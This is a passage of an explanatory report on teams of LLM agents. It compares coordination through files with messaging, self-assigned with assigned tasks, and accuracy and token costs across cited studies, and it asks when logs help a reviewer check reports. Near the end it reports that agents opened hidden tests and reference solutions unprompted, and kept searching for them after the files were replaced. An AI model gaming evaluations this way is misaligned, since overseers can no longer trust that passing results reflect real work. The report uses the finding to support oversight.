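Shared files can replace some messages, because an agent writes a file once and many others can read it. When teams had to coordinate through files on the shared-specification task, output tokens fell by about 25% with four agents and 42% with eight. The saving with eight agents was 36% in one set of runs and 49% in another. Rereading also fell, from 10.5 million to 6.6 million tokens. On the chain task, however, the same rule raised output tokens by 17% with four agents and 10% with eight. Agents on that task already passed their work along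 in files, so the rule only made them create more files. With sixteen agents on the long chain, the rule raised tokens per run from 333,000 to 578,000, and every run succeeded with or without it.

Coordinating through files instead of messages may save tokens, but it can leave a later reader with no record of disagreement. When files were mandatory, a quarter of the shared-specification runs contained no messages. Any objection in those runs would be in a file, and if another agent overwrote that file, the objection could be lost. A team that coordinates through files therefore needs to keep their old versions.

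More talk didn't always settle a question either. In one setup, eight agents each owned one step of an invoice calculation, and all ten runs failed because the agents never agreed whether to round the amounts at every step or only at the end. They discussed this in every run, but no agent owned the decision. A task called "decide how to round", with one owner, might have helped. At the least, a reader would have seen that the task was still open.

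### Letting agents choose their own tasks

In Claude Code, the lead can assign tasks or let teammates claim them. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) compared similar arrangements in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. They gave teams of one to five agents three small programming projects: a mathematics library, a data analysis and a program that draws images. Each project had 20 subtasks with written specifications and tests. The teams used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

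The researchers also varied how many subtasks had to wait for others. In the parallel version, 18 of the 20 were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each step needed the one before it, and in the serial version, sixteen did. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, limits how much faster *n* workers can finish if a share *p* of the work can happen at the same time:

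speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

The researchers set *p* at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three versions, so five agents could finish at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one. Even an unlimited number of agents could only double the speed of the mixed version, because half of the work had to be done in order. The measured speed-ups generally followed this pattern, and the parallel projects gained most.

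When a program assigned the subtasks in advance, the median speed-up across all runs was 1.36. When agents chose their own, it was 0.88, so a typical team took longer than one agent working alone. Self-organizing teams also had a median of 19 failed tests along the way, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks. Agents in the self-organizing teams edited the same files at the same time, rewrote one another's work and tried to start subtasks before the earlier steps existed.

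In one Gemini run, all three agents announced in the first round that they had claimed the same task, a function that formats numbers. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. In another Gemini run, 45% of the replies contributed nothing. An agent with no work left kept announcing that it was idle and congratulated its teammate on each finished task. A Claude agent reported thirteen rounds in a row that it was still blocked. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate inefficiency, so 45% is not a typical rate. Messages like these also make a log harder to use, because a reader looking for one objection has to get past them.

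Self-organizing teams coped better with slow members because a faster agent could pick up unfinished work. Their average agent waited a median of 1.4 seconds per round for the slowest one, compared with 2.6 seconds in teams with fixed assignments.

Even with assigned tasks, splitting up serial work took many more tokens and saved little time. On the serial projects, these teams used an average of 5.83 times the tokens of a single agent and worked 1.13 times as fast.

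The speed-ups measure how soon teams reported finishing, because agents marked their own subtasks as complete and the software didn't confirm that the tests passed. Mieczkowski and colleagues also repeated runs that hit the round limit, which only happened to self-organizing teams, and left out runs that never finished, so the results probably make those teams look better than they were. But the teams with assigned tasks had an advantage too, because the program that assigned the tasks knew all the dependencies in advance. A lead would have to work them out and might get some wrong.

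### Do more agents produce better work?

A team that costs more to run might still be worth it if its work contains fewer errors, because there would be fewer false claims to find. The evidence on whether teams make fewer errors is mixed and depends heavily on the task.

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten benchmarks covering mathematics, reading, programming and following instructions. They ran each system three times on 3,302 questions and once on the 165 tasks of GAIA, which require searching, opening files and using tools. Every system used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that is far behind current ones.

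| System | Accuracy, ten benchmarks | Tokens, relative to single agent | Accuracy, GAIA | Tokens on GAIA, relative to single agent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1.00 | 37.6% | 1.00 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 | 36.4% | 3.42 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 | 38.2% | 4.10 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 | 37.0% | 0.90 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 | 46.7% | 0.72 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 | 39.4% | 1.02 |
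| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 | 35.8% | 0.83 |

Five of the six systems were less accurate than the single agent on the ten benchmarks. ChatEval, in which agents with assigned roles discuss an answer, used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and still did slightly worse overall. It beat the single agent by 22 points on following instructions but solved only 4% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 49% for the single agent.

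The order changed on GAIA. Jarvis, in which a controller plans the work and hands parts of it to other agents, solved 77 tasks while the single agent solved 62, and it used 28% fewer tokens. This is a single run, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but it shows that a team doesn't have to use more tokens than one agent. A single agent can waste many tokens when a long search goes in the wrong direction.

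Fu and colleagues also found signs that merging can lose correct answers. For 371 school mathematics problems, they compared the first answer of ChatEval's mathematics expert with the team's final answer. The discussion corrected 6 wrong answers and made 36 right ones wrong. In one case, the correct answer was still in the agents' responses but missing from the final output, so someone with the message log could have recovered it.

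Comparisons like these often favour teams simply because teams do more computing. In a Stanford study, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) removed this advantage by giving one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions required combining several facts. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% across four models and two sets of questions, and the teams averaged 33.3% to 38.8%. With 10,000, the best kind of team averaged 42.3% and the single agent 42.6%. Teams did better only at the lowest limit, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

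Their explanation resembles Ao and colleagues' theorem, but in practice models lose track of relevant facts in long or confusing material. The researchers imitated this by replacing some of the text with random words. When they replaced 70% of it, a team working in sequence clearly beat the single agent. Adding irrelevant sentences didn't have this effect.

The models in that study had no tools, so the results are only weak evidence about teams whose members read different files or run tests. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four team structures on tasks that do require tools. The comparison covered six benchmarks and up to nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with matched limits on the total number of steps.

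The largest gain came on financial analysis, where teams with a lead agent averaged 63.1% and single agents 34.9%. One agent could study a company's official filings while others looked at the news and its operations. The largest loss came on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where separate agents averaged 17.0% and single agents 56.8%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three steps, while the teams divided these steps among several agents and used their budget on messages. The average effect of using a team across all results was close to zero.

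Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This estimate is rough because their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to. On a benchmark of real software repairs, single agents averaged 52% and every team structure did somewhat worse, but each average comes from only 20 problems per model.

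The paper also reports that agents working separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents working under a lead, but these numbers are easy to misread.

| Structure | Error amplification in the traces |
| :- | :- |
| Separate agents, whose answers the software joins without comparing them | 17.2 |
| Agents that all debate with one another | 7.8 |
| A lead, with some messages between the other members | 5.1 |
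| A lead, with no messages between the other members | 4.4 |

These numbers estimate, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work came from failures of coordination. They don't mean that separate agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Teams failed whole tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did. The amplification figure also didn't significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other measures, such as efficiency. The result gives some reason to have one agent compare findings before they go into a report, but it doesn't show how many false claims that agent would catch.

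### The best recent case for teams

The most favourable results come from newer models on much larger tasks. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 on the 200 tasks of ProgramBench. In each task, agents rebuild a program they can run but whose code they can't see, and hidden tests compare the copy with the original. The lead decided how many workers to use and typically chose four or five.

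Teams scored higher than single agents, but they cost three to seven times as much and were slower. A run took about 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as with one agent if the lead waited for its workers, and 1.4 to 3.1 times as long if the lead kept working in the meantime. At the fast end of that range, the lead had minimal instructions and often acted on partial results or finished before its workers did, and the team scored about six points lower than when the lead waited.

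Most of the benefit came from exploring the program before writing code. Teams that used workers only for planning did as well as teams that used them throughout, at half the cost. A strong lead model with planners running on a cheaper model got 47.5% of an all-strong team's improvement for 13.9% of the added cost. When cheap workers wrote the code, the team did worse than the strong model alone. Adding checkers beyond four didn't help, as their reports became less useful.

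The gains were largest on easy tasks, which fits poorly with the idea that teams stop helping once a single agent does well. The two studies used different models, tasks and scores, so neither result refutes the other. The best use of the extra work also depends on the task. On a second benchmark, which supplied an outline of the code, help with writing the code was more valuable than help with planning.

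The workers in the main experiment could not message one another. Each received a brief and returned its result, and the lead could resume a worker with a further request. This setup is much closer to one-shot delegation than to a team that keeps shared records. When Samway and colleagues let all the agents exchange messages, teams using the two stronger models scored about the same, and teams using the weakest model lost 4.4 to 7.1 points. Most messages were status reports to a lead that would receive the results anyway.

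The extra agents therefore improved the work, but the messages between them did not. If the release manager pays for a message log, she should expect it to help her check the report, not to improve the code.

### When a recorded team is worth its cost

None of these studies measured how well a person could check the finished work, so any rule for choosing a recorded team on those grounds is an inference. A simple version compares the loss that the records might prevent with what they cost. The records are worth having if

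*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the report contains a false claim that matters, and *d* is how much the records increase the reader's chance of catching it in time. *L* is the loss if the claim goes unnoticed, and *C* is the added cost, including the reader's time.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the statement about secrets is false, and the records would raise the release manager's chance of finding out by 20 percentage points. If a leaked password would cost the company $100,000, the records are worth 0.05 × 0.20 × $100,000 = $1,000. If the extra tokens cost $10 and she spends half an hour on the records at $100 an hour, *C* is $60, so the records are worth keeping. For an internal tool where the same mistake would cost $2,000, the records are worth only $20, which is less than they cost. Nobody has measured *d*, so the 20 points are a guess.

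The benefit depends most directly on whether somebody will use the records. If the release manager reads only the final report, *d* is zero and no loss is large enough to justify the added structure. An organization that keeps logs in case of a later investigation may still benefit, but only if it keeps them long enough and someone knows how to search them.

The evidence also has to be quick to check. A message about a password in file 73 is valuable because opening the file takes only a minute. If the team reports that a design will still work with ten times as many customers, the log may show that the tester disagreed, but finding out who was right could take weeks. A second agent's approval is a poor substitute for checking the evidence, as TeamBench's verifiers showed.

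The work should divide into parts that agents can do separately. The experiments on serial tasks show that this keeps overhead down, and it probably also makes the records easier to use, because a reader knows whose transcript to open when each part has one owner. If five agents take turns on a chain of dependent steps, the evidence for a single claim may be spread over five transcripts, and a transcript from one agent doing all the steps would be easier to follow.

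Records are most valuable when a good result could hide how the agents achieved it. Destefanis and Aste found that agents in their main runs had opened the hidden tests and the reference solution, although no prompt had mentioned them. They learned this from the record of which files the agents had read, since the finished code could pass every test without revealing it. They then replaced the hidden files with harmless placeholders and ran 244 more teams, and agents still looked for the files in about four fifths of the runs.

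The release review meets these conditions fairly well, but much of what the release manager needs doesn't require a team. The two readers work on different files and have little to tell each other. The main agent could write its list of tasks to a file before sending out any subagents, and save every brief, report and transcript. The release manager could then look for tasks that nobody did and compare each report with the final answer. With a fourth subagent to check the logging code, this would use 372,000 tokens in the invented budget instead of 454,000.

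A team has a clearer advantage when one member's discovery should change what another is doing. If the tester sees an error handler print a password, it can tell both readers to look for similar handlers while they still have their files open. With one-shot delegation, the main agent would learn of the password only from the tester's report and would then have to send new subagents to reread the files. On a long job with many such discoveries, the team might even use less compute.

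If she chooses a team, the experiments suggest keeping it small and having the lead assign the tasks. The lead should give every shared decision an owner and wait for all the results before writing the report. Cheaper models may be good enough for exploring the code, though nobody has tested whether their claims are harder to verify.

### When a cited report is enough

One-shot delegation is better when a report will contain only a few claims and the reader can open the source of each one. For the question about the Australian motorway, a reader could discover that the date was false by following its citation, so a task list and a message log would have added little.

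It is also enough when a program can test the result directly. If a subagent repairs a function and independent tests cover everything the function should do, the reader has little need to know how the agents divided the work. However, the agents must not have access to the tests.

Short jobs, and jobs in which every step depends on the last, may not need even one subagent. A single agent produces one transcript, with no handoffs in which a caveat could get lost.

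In all of these cases, the brief should ask for a source for every important claim and a list of what the subagent didn't check, and somebody should keep the transcripts. Keeping them costs almost nothing compared with producing them, and it lets the release manager wait to pay for extra structure until she has a reason to want it. If she opens three citations and one doesn't support its claim, she can send a second subagent to check the rest or set up a team for the part of the work that now looks doubtful. But all three citations could support their claims while a false claim elsewhere goes unnoticed, so for a claim that could cost the company $100,000, she should arrange the separate check from the start.
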